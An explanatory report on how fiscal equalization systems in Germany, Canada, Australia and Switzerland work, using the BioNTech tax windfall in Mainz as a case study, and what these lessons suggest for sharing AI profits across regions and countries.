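# What fiscal equalization systems teach about sharing AI rents across jurisdictions

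## What are fiscal equalization and AI rents?

Fiscal equalization is a transfer of money that narrows differences between governments in the revenue they can raise or in what public services cost them. Most rich countries practice some form of it. Canada's federal government pays provinces with weak tax bases each year, Germany's richer states give part of their tax revenue to poorer ones, and Japan's central government tops up municipalities whose own taxes cannot pay for a standard set of services. These transfers averaged 3.6% of all government spending around 2017 in sixteen members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, according to the OECD's *Evaluating fiscal equalisation* (2022). They ranged from 0.6% in Belgium to 9.9% in Australia.

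Artificial intelligence raises a related problem on a larger scale. The companies that design the chips, own the data centers and develop the models are concentrated in a few places, and some of them earn unusually high profits. Could governments share those profits with regions and countries that do not host the industry, through the methods federations already use to share revenue?

### Fiscal capacity and expenditure need

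Suppose two regions of one country each tax income at 10%. Income averages $60,000 per resident in the first and $40,000 in the second, so the first government collects $6,000 per resident and the second $4,000. Economists say the regions differ in fiscal capacity, which is the revenue per resident a government could raise at standard tax rates. Capacity depends on the tax base, so a region that halves its rates collects less money but has the same capacity. An oil field, a port or a cluster of profitable companies can raise a region's capacity far above its neighbors'.

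Governments also face different costs. A region with many children needs more teachers, and a sparsely populated one pays more to put a hospital within reach of each patient. Expenditure need is what it would cost a government to provide a standard level of services to its residents. This measure is also based on a standard rather than on actual spending, so a government does not increase its need by spending wastefully.

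A jurisdiction can have both high capacity and high need. A remote mining region, for example, may have high revenue and high costs. The OECD found that in countries that compensate heavily for costs, revenue per resident is often more unequal after the transfers than before, because some governments with above-average revenue receive extra money for above-average costs. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the transfers were meant to equalize.

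Fiscal equalization usually aims to let each government offer similar services at similar tax rates. Most of the money comes without conditions, so a government that receives it may hire nurses or cut taxes. The case for equalization rests on efficiency as well as fairness. If a richer region can offer better schools for the same tax, families and firms may move there for the schools alone, even when they would be more productive where they were.

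### Who pays, and to whom

In a horizontal transfer, a richer government pays a poorer one at the same level, such as state to state or town to town. In a vertical transfer, the central government pays. Most countries in the OECD's survey use only vertical transfers. Lithuania is a rare exception where local governments supply all of the money. Horizontal payments make up 34% of the total in Switzerland and 9% in Germany.

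The distinction between vertical and horizontal transfers affects how visible the cost is more than who bears it. Alberta's government doesn't pay New Brunswick's directly, because Canada's equalization payments come out of the federal budget. But Albertans lose on balance, because they have higher incomes, pay more federal tax per head and receive no equalization. From here on, a donor is a government, or its taxpayers, that loses on balance from equalization, and a recipient is one that gains. The distinction also matters where there is no central government, because a vertical transfer requires a higher-level treasury with its own revenue.

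Equalization goes to governments, while welfare payments go to people. It therefore benefits a millionaire in a poor province, who uses the roads it helps pay for, but not a destitute family in a rich one. It also differs from foreign aid, where the donor decides how much to give, to whom and often for which project, and can stop. Governments that receive equalization have a claim to it under their country's own law, usually set by a published formula, and their voters help elect the parliament that writes the rules.

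### Economic rent

Economists use "rent" to mean a return above what is needed to keep capital, labor or land in its current use. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into a data center when other investments of similar risk would pay $8 million a year. That $8 million is the normal return, and the investor would have gone elsewhere without the prospect of earning it. If the data center earns $20 million a year, the other $12 million is rent.

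If the government taxes the rent at 50%, it collects $6 million and the investor keeps $14 million. That is still more than the $8 million available elsewhere, so the investor builds the data center. A 50% tax on the whole return would not stop this project either, since it leaves the investor $10 million. But it would stop a second project that earns exactly $8 million, because the investor would keep only $4 million. The government would then collect nothing from that project. Under the tax on rent, the second project would owe nothing and go ahead.

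Korinek and Lockwood conclude in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that, in general, a tax on rent does not reduce efficiency, whereas a tax on the normal return discourages people from accumulating capital. They recommend taxing rents heavily "where feasible", which is an important qualification. In theory, a cash-flow tax isolates rent because a company deducts the full cost of its investments at once and gets no deduction for interest. But the government must then treat losses the same way as gains, in effect sharing the cost of failed projects, which is difficult in practice.

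Risk makes rent even harder to recognize. If ten start-ups each spend $100 million, nine fail, and the tenth pays back $1.08 billion a year later, the winner's profit looks like an enormous rent. But the ten together earned 8%, and investors who had expected less might not have funded any of them. Korinek and Lockwood warn that high returns may be compensation for bearing this kind of risk. Many AI investments carry it, and nobody can yet say with confidence how much of a successful AI company's profit is rent.

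The data center example concerned whether to invest. If the owner can earn or report the same profit in another country, a tax on rent can still change where they do so. Software can be moved abroad more easily than land, which economists have long favored taxing because it cannot move.

### Where AI rents may arise

AI rents are economic rents earned in making and selling AI, including chips, cloud computing and models. Korinek and Lockwood write that these rents may come from market concentration or from fixed factors, which are inputs that nobody can easily reproduce, such as land or a unique dataset.

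Both could be at work in chips. Nvidia, an American designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI notes in *AI chips* that demand still exceeds supply, and a company selling a scarce product can charge more than it needs to stay in business.

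The next layer is the cloud, the large data centers whose owners use the chips themselves or rent out time on them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the layer above the cloud. They can charge a premium as long as cheaper models remain noticeably worse. Above them are application sellers, other firms that build products on those models.

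The last layer is the users. A law firm that halves its research costs with AI keeps the saving as profit if its rivals cannot do the same. If they can, competition pushes fees down and the saving goes to clients. These are strictly gains from using AI, not AI rents, but the harder chip makers and developers compete on price, the more of the benefit goes to users and the less rent is left to share.

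Profits are currently spread very unevenly across these layers. Chip companies earn a great deal, while some developers of leading models still lose money. This pattern could change, so a sharing arrangement that fits it could miss the rents of ten years from now.

### The geography of AI production

No statistical office publishes figures on AI rents by location. The available figures show where companies put computing power, investment and staff, which roughly indicates where rents might arise but not how large they are.

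Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies, is similarly concentrated. Firms based in the United States attracted about 75% of the world's AI venture capital in 2025, or $194 billion, compared with 6% for the European Union, 5% for China and 5% for the United Kingdom, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). These figures exclude what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own earnings, so they probably understate China's investment in AI.

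China looks much stronger when measured by models than by revenue. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A country can evidently produce good models without generating much taxable income.

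Ownership of AI firms is more widely spread than production. The OECD traces about 56% of the money invested in AI firms in 2025 to investors in the United States, while American firms received 75%. Some of the eventual profit will therefore belong to foreigners, and it is an open question whether the country where a company operates or the country where its owners live should tax it.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) adopt the terms "Compute North" for the few rich countries that hold the advanced chips and "Compute South" for those that must rent access to them. They want governments to tax AI where people use it, because only Compute North countries can set tax rates on the chips and the companies.

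Within the United States, AI funding is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area. Companies there took about 60% of the world's AI start-up funding in 2025, or some $126 billion, according to figures from the data firm Crunchbase in TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026). Crunchbase's total is smaller than the OECD's, but on its figures the Bay Area received three-quarters of the funding for American AI firms. Jain (2026), in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, an analysis on an investor's blog, put 91% of the market value of the world's privately held AI companies within an hour's radius there.

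Jobs are less concentrated than capital. *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), a Brookings study of 195 metropolitan areas, found that the Bay Area had 13% of American job postings for AI skills. The top 30 areas had 67%, according to Site Selection's *How AI is changing the future of work*, which cites the same study. Muro and Liu (2021), in *How to prevent a winner-take-most outcome for the U.S. AI economy*, warned of a lasting "superstar" geography. Four years later, Brookings saw AI work beginning to spread to more cities but still found little activity in many places.

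*Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) found that 87% of operating U.S. data centers are in urban areas, but 67% of the more than 1,500 in development are in rural ones. *Data Center Development Is Booming in States That Voted For Trump* (Thomas, 2026) lists Ellendale, North Dakota; Pecos, Texas; and Richland Parish, Louisiana among the hosts. Host communities may be able to tax these very large buildings, but the profit from what runs inside may belong to a company in California or appear in the accounts of a subsidiary abroad.

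### Three levels of sharing

Localities are the lowest level of government that could share AI rents with each other. A rural county with a new data center may collect far more property tax per resident than the county next door, whose residents may live with the same power lines and traffic. A state legislature can require the two counties to share that revenue.

The next level is between regions of one country, where California is the natural case. *California's AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits* (Webster, 2026) reported in May that the state's Legislative Analyst traced a surge in tax revenue to AI-related companies. The same office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) has a whole section on the risk from the stock market. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reported in November that the deficit could reach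 $35 billion a year by 2028-29 if the AI boom ends abruptly in 2027. The United States, unlike Canada, Australia or Germany, has no general equalization program, so other states have no claim on the surge and would not have to help with the deficit.

The third level is between countries. Here the gaps are widest, and no legislature can order anyone to share.

Equalization is a relevant precedent for sharing AI rents because it deals with revenue that one place receives because of geology, history or where a company has its head office, and divides it among governments that keep their own taxes and budgets. Federations have done this for decades, through oil booms and busts and despite donors' protests, so there is a long record of what went wrong. But nearly all of that record comes from within single countries, where a parliament can levy the tax and a court can enforce the payment. The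 European Union is the closest to an intermediate case. It moves much smaller sums among member states that run their own tax systems.

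## How does an equalization formula decide who pays and who receives?

An equalization formula compares each regional government's ability to raise revenue against a standard. A region below the standard gains money, and in some countries a region above it loses some. Countries differ in what they count, how much of the gap they close and who supplies the money.

Germany is a good place to begin because its finance ministry publishes every step of the calculation and its system is highly redistributive. It is one of the two most redistributive among the federations compared in *Intergovernmental fiscal transfers and fiscal equalization in a time of consolidation* (Dougherty, Montes Nebreda and Urrutia, 2025), an OECD working paper on eight countries.

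### The German calculation

Germany's sixteen states share the main taxes with the federal government and the municipalities, including value-added tax (VAT), which raised €310.2 billion in 2025. The states' share of VAT was 48.8%, or about €151 billion, according to the federal finance ministry's *Der bundesstaatliche Finanzausgleich im Jahr 2025* (2026). Each state starts with the same amount of VAT per resident, and equalization then raises or lowers that amount.

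The ministry measures a state's capacity by adding its own tax revenue, its equal share of VAT and 75% of what its municipalities can raise. It sets each state's standard by dividing the sixteen states' total capacity among them in proportion to population. For this calculation, each resident of the three city-states, Berlin, Hamburg and Bremen, counts as 1.35 people, and three thinly populated eastern states get a much smaller increase.

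A state whose fiscal capacity is above its standard gives up 63% of the excess, and a state below its standard receives 63% of the shortfall. Because the standards divide up the capacity that exists, total excesses equal total shortfalls, so applying the same rate to both funds the payments without outside money.

In 2025 Bavaria had 123.9% of its standard, an excess of about €18.5 billion. It gave up 63% of that excess, or €11.7 billion, and ended with 108.9%. Bremen had 70.8% of its standard. It received 63% of its shortfall, or €1.0 billion, and ended with 89.2%. The formula redistributed €20.0 billion in total. Bavaria gave up more than half of that, Baden-Württemberg and Hesse about €4.0 billion each, and Hamburg €0.3 billion. The other twelve states gained.

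The federal government then adds its own money. A state still below 99.75% of its standard receives a grant for 80% of the remaining gap. Bremen was 10.55 percentage points short, so its grant covered 8.4 points and raised it to 97.6% of its standard. All twelve recipients qualified, at a cost of €8.8 billion. Smaller grants for states with very weak municipalities or little federal research funding brought the total to €10.5 billion. A further €0.8 billion went to states with special burdens, such as the fixed cost of running a small state's government.

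| State, 2025 | Capacity before, % of standard | Gain or loss between states, € billion | After that step, % | After federal grants, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | 123.9 | −11.7 | 108.9 | 108.9 |
| Hesse | 117.3 | −4.0 | 106.4 | 106.4 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 98.5 | +1.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Berlin | 77.0 | +4.2 | 91.5 | 98.1 |
| Thuringia | 71.3 | +2.2 | 89.4 | 101.0 |
| Bremen | 70.8 | +1.0 | 89.2 | 97.6 |

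*Source: BMF. The last column leaves out the grants for special burdens.*

Thuringia ranked second from last among the German states before transfers and fifth after them, above its own standard. Germany's constitution rules out full leveling and does not let equalization reverse the order of the states, but it exempts the grants for weak municipalities and for research.

Until 2019, Germany's richer states made equalization payments from their budgets. Now they receive less VAT revenue instead. Heinemann (2021), in *Der neue Finanzausgleich zwischen Bund und Ländern*, expected this change to calm the public debate because the amounts no longer appear in state budgets, but concluded that the underlying method had hardly changed.

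Much of the redistribution happens before the 63% rate applies. In 2025, taxes that stay in the state where they arise brought Thuringia 53.9% of the average per resident and Hamburg 152.2%. Every state then receives the same amount of VAT per resident, although people in richer states tend to spend more. Heinemann calls this "indirect" redistribution. Sharing a common tax by population can narrow gaps without anyone measuring fiscal capacity.

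The weight for city-states determines whether Berlin pays or receives. BMF's *Erste Verordnung zur Durchführung des Finanzausgleichsgesetzes im Ausgleichsjahr 2026* (2026), the regulation behind this year's provisional payments, contains the amounts in euros for the twelve months to September 2025. These amounts imply that Berlin had a capacity of about €6,080 per actual resident, slightly above the national average of €5,990. If every resident counted as one person, Berlin would have paid a small amount. With the weight, it received €4.2 billion, more than any other state. Bremen would still have been a recipient without the weight, but its capacity would have been 94% of the average instead of 72%.

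The usual justification for the weight is that city-states have higher costs. The weight is therefore a rough allowance for expenditure need in a formula otherwise based almost entirely on revenue.

### Why formulas use standard tax rates

Most equalization formulas estimate what each government would collect at a standard tax rate. If they used actual revenue instead, a state could cut its tax rates, appear poorer and receive compensation from the others.

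Germany's tax on property purchases shows how this works. In the twelve months to September 2025, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia had almost the same tax base, about €53 billion of property each. Bavaria taxed it at 3.5% and collected €1.9 billion, while North Rhine-Westphalia taxed it at 6.5% and collected €3.5 billion. The ministry applies the national average rate, about 5.3%, to both states and credits each with roughly €2.8 billion, regardless of what it collected. The other states therefore do not compensate Bavaria for the revenue it gives up by taxing property buyers at a lower rate.

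The ministry treats municipal property and business taxes in the same way. Dougherty and colleagues say Germany counts actual revenue, which is true of most of the money but not of these taxes. Income and corporation tax rates are the same everywhere in Germany, so they don't need to be standardized.

A representative tax system extends the method to a region's whole revenue. It measures fiscal capacity by applying average tax rates to each region's actual tax bases. This works less well where the base depends on policy. The OECD gives the example of zoning, which affects how much taxable property a town has. A town that blocks all building will appear to have low fiscal capacity even when average rates are applied.

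The method also depends on several regions having the same kind of tax base. If nearly all of a base lies in one region, that region's own tax rate largely determines the average. The region can then reduce its measured capacity by cutting its rate, which standard rates were meant to prevent. A tax on AI profits could have this problem because those profits are so concentrated.

### Canada: federal money up to a standard

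Canada uses a representative tax system for its ten provinces. It groups their revenue into five categories: personal income, business income, consumption, property and natural resources. The formula counts only half of natural resource revenue. Before a 2007 reform, the system had 34 categories. The OECD says the change was meant to make payments depend less on provinces' own policy choices.

The federal government estimates what each province could raise per resident at roughly average rates, and compares the result with the average for all provinces. Suppose the average is $10,000 and one province could raise $8,500. That province would receive $1,500 per resident, whether it actually collects $7,000 or $9,500. A province that could raise $12,000 would receive nothing, but it would also pay nothing because the money comes from the federal budget.

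Canada's equalization program costs about 0.8% of GDP, according to Dougherty and colleagues. The formula ignores differences in what it costs provinces to provide services. A province that must run small hospitals in remote places receives the same as one with equal fiscal capacity and a compact population. Separate federal transfers help both provinces fund health and social services, but Ottawa pays these per resident, and they are not part of equalization.

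This makes the Canadian formula comparatively easy to explain. Its weakness is that two provinces with the same revenue per resident may be unable to offer the same services.

### Australia: capacity and need together

In Australia, an independent body called the Commonwealth Grants Commission estimates how much revenue each state could raise at standard rates and how much standard services would cost there. The transfer fills the gap between the two and is funded by the goods and services tax (GST), Australia's version of VAT.

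Assessing costs takes a lot of information. The commission considers dozens of factors, including remoteness, age, Indigenous status, public sector wages and kilometers of road. As far as possible, it chooses factors that a state government cannot change. Other countries have used far less detail. The OECD notes that India's formula once represented cost differences with two variables, forest cover and surface area.

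Filling the gap between what a region can raise and what standard services cost can send more money to the richer region. Take two regions whose governments can raise $6,000 and $4,000 per resident. Standard services cost $9,000 per resident in the first, where people live far apart, and $6,500 in the second. The first therefore receives $3,000 per resident and the second $2,500. The transfer widens the difference in their revenues from $2,000 to $2,500 per resident, but both can now pay for the same services.

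When the OECD surveyed governments in 2019, Australia aimed to close these gaps completely. Its equalization system was also the largest relative to government spending among the sixteen OECD members compared. These are probably connected, since the OECD found that systems that compensate more for costs tend to be larger.

But need is harder to observe than income. Someone has to decide what a standard school costs in the desert, and each such judgment shifts money between states. An independent commission keeps state governments from making these judgments themselves, though the commission still has to make them.

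### Switzerland: a guaranteed minimum

Switzerland's cantons set their own taxes and compete for residents and companies. The richest has almost four times the fiscal capacity of the poorest. The Swiss formula, in force since 2008, guarantees a minimum rather than trying to remove most of that difference.

An index of each canton's potential tax base per resident determines who pays. The federal government and the richer cantons fund the payments, with the federal government contributing more. Cantons below 70% of the national average all end up at 86.5% of it, according to Dougherty and colleagues. A canton that starts above another cannot end below it, so this stage does not produce the changes in ranking seen in Germany.

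Separate federal grants compensate cantons for costs and make up 15% to 20% of all equalization money. Some go to mountainous and thinly populated cantons, and others to cantons with more poverty, more elderly people or the burdens of a large city. Several of the cities are in rich cantons, and these grants were among the concessions that won the rich cantons' consent.

The guarantee is clear enough for voters to check, and it leaves room for tax competition. But a floor of 86.5% allows large differences above it. This suits a country whose cantons want to remain different, but it would satisfy few people in Germany.

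### What a region keeps of an extra euro

Suppose a region's tax base grows enough to yield one more euro at standard rates. In a system like Germany's, its capacity rises by one euro. Its standard rises too, because the standard is a share of the national total. If *r* is the equalization rate and *s* is the region's share of the population, the region loses *r*(1 − *s*) and keeps:

1 − *r*(1 − *s*)

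For a small region, *s* is close to zero, so the result is roughly 1 − *r*. The region keeps about 37 cents of the extra euro at a rate of 63%, 10 cents at 90%, and nothing at 100%.

Bavaria has about 15.5% of Germany's weighted population, so the state keeps 47 cents of each additional euro of its own tax revenue. If an AI company added €1 billion a year to that revenue, Bavaria would have about €467 million more to spend, and the rest would reach the other states through their shares of VAT. For municipal revenue, the figure is about 60 cents per euro, because only 75% of that revenue counts in the formula.

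Bremen keeps far less because two of its transfers shrink when its tax revenue rises. For every extra €100 of state tax revenue, it receives €62.30 less from the other states. Its federal grant also falls by €29.30 because its capacity is now closer to the standard, which leaves Bremen with €8.40. The headline rate of 63% doesn't include the loss of federal grant, so working out what a state keeps requires adding up all the transfers that depend on capacity. The formula softens the effect slightly in both states by disregarding 12% of any tax growth above the national average.

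Because the formula uses the average tax rate to measure capacity, a government keeps much more of the extra revenue when it taxes its residents at a higher rate than when it makes the region richer and its tax base grows. If Bavaria raised its tax on property purchases and collected one more euro, its measured capacity would hardly change, and it would keep about 98 cents.

In Canada, only recipient provinces lose equalization when their fiscal capacity grows. A poor province that closes part of its gap loses nearly a dollar of equalization for each dollar of added capacity, although the formula averages several years, which delays the loss. Alberta loses no equalization when its economy grows, because it receives none. In Switzerland, a canton that climbs from 60% to 65% of the average still ends at 86.5% after equalization. The poorest Swiss cantons therefore gain nothing from a small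 increase in capacity, even though Switzerland redistributes less overall than Germany.

This arithmetic is the main argument for partial equalization. According to the OECD, Belgium closes 80% of the gap and Lithuania 90%, partly to leave governments a reason to develop their own revenue. The argument for going further is that two regions can offer the same services at the same tax rates only if the whole gap is closed. How strongly governments respond to the lost revenue is an empirical question, and a state may want a new employer for the jobs even if most of the tax goes elsewhere.

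### Fixed pots and open-ended promises

When a formula closes a set share of every gap, nobody knows the cost in advance. Transfers between German states rose from €14.8 billion in 2020, when the pandemic weakened tax revenue, to €20.0 billion in 2025, and the donor states pay that increase. The main federal grant is also open-ended, and it rose from €6.6 billion to €8.8 billion over the same period.

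Federal costs can rise because a rich state gets richer. If Bavaria gained the €1 billion from the earlier example, the standard would rise for all twelve recipients, leaving each further below it. Under the current rules, the federal government would owe them about €180 million more in supplementary grants, whether or not it had gained any tax revenue from the same boom.

Canada limits its exposure by tying growth in total equalization payments to growth in GDP. The federal treasury can plan for that, but if the gaps between provinces grow faster than GDP, the total may be too small to bring every recipient up to the standard. Australia distributes whatever the GST brings in. The formula determines only how the states divide that revenue, so an extra dollar for one state must come from the others.

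A fund financed by shared taxes also shrinks when revenue from those taxes falls. Spain's regions pool 75% of the standard yield of their main taxes, and the central government adds money. After the financial crisis of 2008, the system redistributed €10 billion to €20 billion a year less than in 2007, according to Dougherty and colleagues. Recipients had less protection just when their own revenue was weak. An arrangement financed from AI profits would have the same problem if those profits proved volatile.

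Governments must also choose the timing of payments. Canada's use of averages makes payments predictable but slow to respond when a province's economy collapses. Germany makes provisional payments and corrects them every quarter as tax receipts come in.

### How far transfers reduce disparities

Economists often use a Gini coefficient to measure how much revenue per resident differs between governments. It is 0 if all governments have the same amount and approaches 1 if a single government has nearly everything. The OECD calculated it before and after equalization, using data from 2016 to 2018 for most countries.

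| Country | Gini before | Gini after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.07 | 0.02 | −71% |
| Canada | 0.08 | 0.04 | −50% |
| Switzerland | 0.21 | 0.20 | −5% |
| Australia | 0.12 | 0.14 | +17% |

*Source: OECD, federal countries, 2016–17.*

Australia's increase is not a sign of failure, as the two-region example showed. Its Gini after equalization was zero when measured against assessed need. But this means only that the money matched the commission's assessment. It does not measure whether a school in the outback was as good as one in Sydney, and the OECD found that reviews of equalization rarely check such results.

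The figures are also several years old, and Germany has changed its formula since. For 2025, BMF reports a gap between the strongest and weakest states of 53 percentage points before equalization, 19.6 after the transfers between states, and 11.2 after the main federal grants. Dougherty and colleagues give a final gap of about 7 points, which looks too low compared with BMF's table. For Canada, they estimate that equalization cuts the Gini from about 0.11 to 0.06. That is a reduction of nearly half, close to the OECD's older result.

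More surprisingly, they found that the equalizing effect of transfers had weakened over the previous decade in almost all of the eight countries. Many recent reforms had contributed to this. The main examples are Germany's 2020 reform and Switzerland's changes from 2020 onward.

Germany's reform made the terms more generous to poor states. Heinemann reports that the main federal grant previously closed 77.5% of the gap to 99.5% of the standard. Dougherty and colleagues put the new target at 99.75%, though they describe the old system as practically full equalization. The change was larger for rich states. Under the old graduated schedule, a state with 130% of the average ended at 109%, according to the OECD, while the new flat 63% rate leaves it with about 111%. The old schedule also applied after an earlier round had already moved some VAT revenue to weak states. The richest states therefore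 keep more than they used to, and federal taxpayers cover more of the cost of supporting the poorest.

In Switzerland, the reform increased grants for social burdens and cities. Much of this money goes to rich urban cantons, so it partly offsets the equalizing effect of payments to poor cantons. By 2025, fiscal inequality between cantons was at its highest in twenty years. Dougherty and colleagues attribute this partly to the recent reforms and to temporary funds, which both limited equalization.

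The United States and Mexico were the two exceptions to the weakening trend. Neither has a formal equalization program, but large federal spending packages happened to increase redistribution. That effect may not last. In 2006, 2007 and 2016, federal grants slightly widened the differences between American states, mainly because of Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. The federal government pays a share of what each state spends on Medicaid. Poorer states receive a higher percentage, but richer states spend more on health care, and in those years their higher spending outweighed the lower percentage.

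## What happens when one company's profits fill one region's treasury?

BioNTech, a biotechnology company in Mainz, Germany, had revenue of €482 million in 2020. After it developed a Covid-19 vaccine with the American drug maker Pfizer, its managers expected €16 billion to €17 billion for 2021, according to Hetzner (2022), in *Pfizer’s vaccine didn’t just ward off COVID*. Its tax payments rose as abruptly. Much of the tax went first to Mainz and its state, Rhineland-Palatinate, which had received equalization money for decades. This is the closest precedent for a surge in AI profits, because a new technology made one company very profitable and the tax went to the place where that company happened to be based.

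### Where BioNTech's tax went

German companies pay two main taxes on profit. The federal government and the states split corporation tax equally, while municipalities levy a trade tax at rates they choose. In the last quarter of 2021, BioNTech paid about €1.7 billion in corporation tax and €1.67 billion in trade tax. Of the trade tax, Mainz received €1.1 billion, the smaller city of Idar-Oberstein €200 million, and Marburg, across the state border in Hesse, €370 million.

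These figures are estimates by three officials in the finance ministries of Hesse and Baden-Württemberg, who traced the money in 2022 and wrote in a personal capacity. They inferred the corporation tax from official statistics for November 2021, a month when that tax normally brings in almost nothing. They relied on press reports for the trade tax.

Rhineland-Palatinate's half of the corporation tax came to €850 million. This revenue raised the state's fiscal capacity above the standard, so for 2021 it gave up €287 million instead of receiving €164 million from the other states, a difference of €451 million. It also lost €36 million in general federal grants and €77 million in grants for states with little federal research funding. The research grants stop entirely once a state reaches 99.75% of its standard, so a small rise in capacity can cost a state the full amount. After these losses,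 Rhineland-Palatinate kept €286 million of the €850 million.

The larger loss came a year later. The federal finance ministry measures municipal capacity by dividing the trade tax that all German municipalities collect in the current year among the states according to their tax bases in the previous year. The payments to Mainz and Idar-Oberstein in 2021 therefore raised Rhineland-Palatinate's measured capacity in 2022. The officials estimated that this would cost the state almost €800 million in transfers and grants. The state also had to pass €200 million of its corporation tax to Hesse for the Marburg plant, although equalization made up for that.

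| Change in revenue, € million | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland-Palatinate, state | +286 | −735 | −450 |
| Rhineland-Palatinate, municipalities | +1,300 | −104 | +1,196 |
| Hesse, state | +30 | −29 | +1 |
| Hesse, municipalities | +370 | −32 | +338 |
| Other fourteen states | +500 | +948 | +1,448 |
| Federal government | +884 | −47 | +837 |

*Estimates from early 2022, assuming that BioNTech paid no more tax after 2021. Rounding affects some totals.*

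The other states gained more than Rhineland-Palatinate and its municipalities together, which kept about €750 million of the €3.37 billion. Within Rhineland-Palatinate, two cities gained and the state budget lost, because the formula charges a state for its municipalities' revenue whether or not the state has access to the money. The estimates leave out the state's own system for sharing revenue among municipalities, through which some of the cities' gain would flow back. Mainz set money aside for this in 2022.

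The officials themselves called it unrealistic to assume that BioNTech would pay nothing after 2021. They also calculated that if it earned half as much taxable profit in 2022, the state would keep another €169 million, too little to cover the €450 million loss.

The loss is simulated, but Rhineland-Palatinate did go from recipient to contributor. It gave up €287 million for 2021 and €107 million for 2022, its first contributions since German equalization began in 1950, according to Institut Arbeit und Wirtschaft's *Finanzkraftausgleich 2022* (2023). The institute could not determine how much of the state's fiscal strength in 2022 still came from BioNTech. By 2025 the state was a recipient again.

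### A tax cut that someone else pays for

Mainz used its new wealth to compete for companies. For 2022 it cut its trade tax multiplier, the number that sets the local rate, from 440 to 310, when the national average was about 400. This lowered the tax from roughly 15.4% to 10.9% of profit. Marburg planned a smaller cut, and Idar-Oberstein kept its rate unchanged.

Because the formula applies the average rate, other states do not compensate Mainz for the revenue it gives up, but Mainz does not bear the whole cost. The officials modeled a permanent BioNTech effect just large enough to bring Rhineland-Palatinate up to its standard. Its municipalities would collect €514 million a year in extra trade tax, while the formula would credit them with €712 million. Three-quarters of the credited amount, more than the municipalities would collect, would count toward the state's capacity. The state budget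 would lose €446 million a year and the municipalities would gain €459 million, so only €13 million of the €832 million in extra revenue would stay in Rhineland-Palatinate.

That extreme result depends on the city's tax cut and on the state still being poor enough, without BioNTech, to receive federal grants that it could lose.

Before the vaccine boom, Scherf argued in *Länderfinanzausgleich 2020* (2020) that the 2020 reform made old defects worse, and he proposed letting states keep more of any additional revenue. He returned to the subject in *Defekte des Länderfinanzausgleichs und der Fall Biontech* (2022), a paper on the BioNTech case.

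Rhineland-Palatinate invested in its economy even though it presumably knew how little of the resulting tax it would keep. According to Institut Arbeit und Wirtschaft, its government had put about €200 million into research in Mainz over the previous ten years, and in 2021 it planned another €100 million. This is evidence against the worry that states that keep so little will not invest. The institute is concerned instead that a rich state that spends the same amount with the same success recovers more of its money, and so has more to invest the next time. For AI, this would favor regions that already have the industry over those trying to attract it.

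### What happened when the revenue fell

In January 2022 the mayor of Mainz told Hetzner that the city would pay off its roughly €1 billion debt by the end of the year. He also wanted to build a biotechnology center and improve public transport. The boom lasted two budget years. Tax revenue then fell from €1,374 million in 2022 to €473 million in 2023, or from €6,208 to €2,119 per resident, according to Landeshauptstadt Mainz's *Jahresabschluss 2024*, the city's annual accounts. The city reported another deficit for 2025 in *Mainz City to Post Lower Deficit in 2025* (2026).

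| Mainz, € million | Surplus or deficit | Debt at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +40 | 1,171 |
| 2021 | +651 | 918 |
| 2022 | +479 | 650 |
| 2023 | −103 | 475 |
| 2024 | −58 | 457 |
| 2025 | −64 | 513 |

*Sources: Landeshauptstadt Mainz; City of Mainz for 2025.*

Mainz's deficit for 2025 would have been about €109 million if the city had not released the last of the reserve it set aside in 2022 for sharing revenue with other municipalities. Mainz never paid off all its debt, but it owes less than half of what it did in 2020. Some of the remaining debt is in loans that the city could not repay early without a large penalty.

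The city blames the deficits mainly on rising staff and social costs, and says that trade tax revenue has returned to normal. But it also budgeted for €831 million in taxes in 2024 and collected only €624 million. The multiplier was still 310 that year, so the city collected about 30% less on each euro of taxable profit than it would have at the old rate. A higher rate might have driven some companies away, so the cut may have cost somewhat less than that figure suggests.

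In 2024 Mainz still received no grants for new projects because its budgets for 2021 and 2022 had looked so healthy. It also had trouble spending its money on buildings. According to the accounts, the city carries out only about 20% of its planned investment because of slow permits and a lack of staff.

By April 2026 the state's supervisory authority was approving Mainz's budget only with conditions. It allowed €75 million of the €223 million the city had requested for investment, and criticized the city council for failing to make promised savings or raise tax rates further, according to the city's *ADD approves Mainz city budget subject to conditions* (2026). Idar-Oberstein planned a deficit of €14 million for 2025 and needed short-term loans for the first time since 2021. Health Policy Watch reports that BioNTech intends to close its plants in Idar-Oberstein and Marburg by the end of 2027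 and leave vaccine production to Pfizer.

Mainz is still better off in some respects than before the pandemic. It rose from 153rd place in a ranking of 400 German regions in 2022 to 2nd in 2024, and was 14th in 2026, according to the City of Mainz's *Study confirms Mainz as one of the strongest economic locations in Germany* (2026). A place can have a strong economy and a weak budget, especially if it has made lasting commitments based on temporary revenue.

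### Switzerland splits a new tax in advance

Before Switzerland collected any money from a new tax on multinationals, it had to decide who would receive the revenue. The global minimum tax, an international agreement, calls for large multinationals to pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they earn them. Several Swiss cantons charged less, including Zug at about 12% and Basel-Stadt at about 13%. In June 2023 Swiss voters approved a top-up tax to close the gap, and it took effect in 2024.

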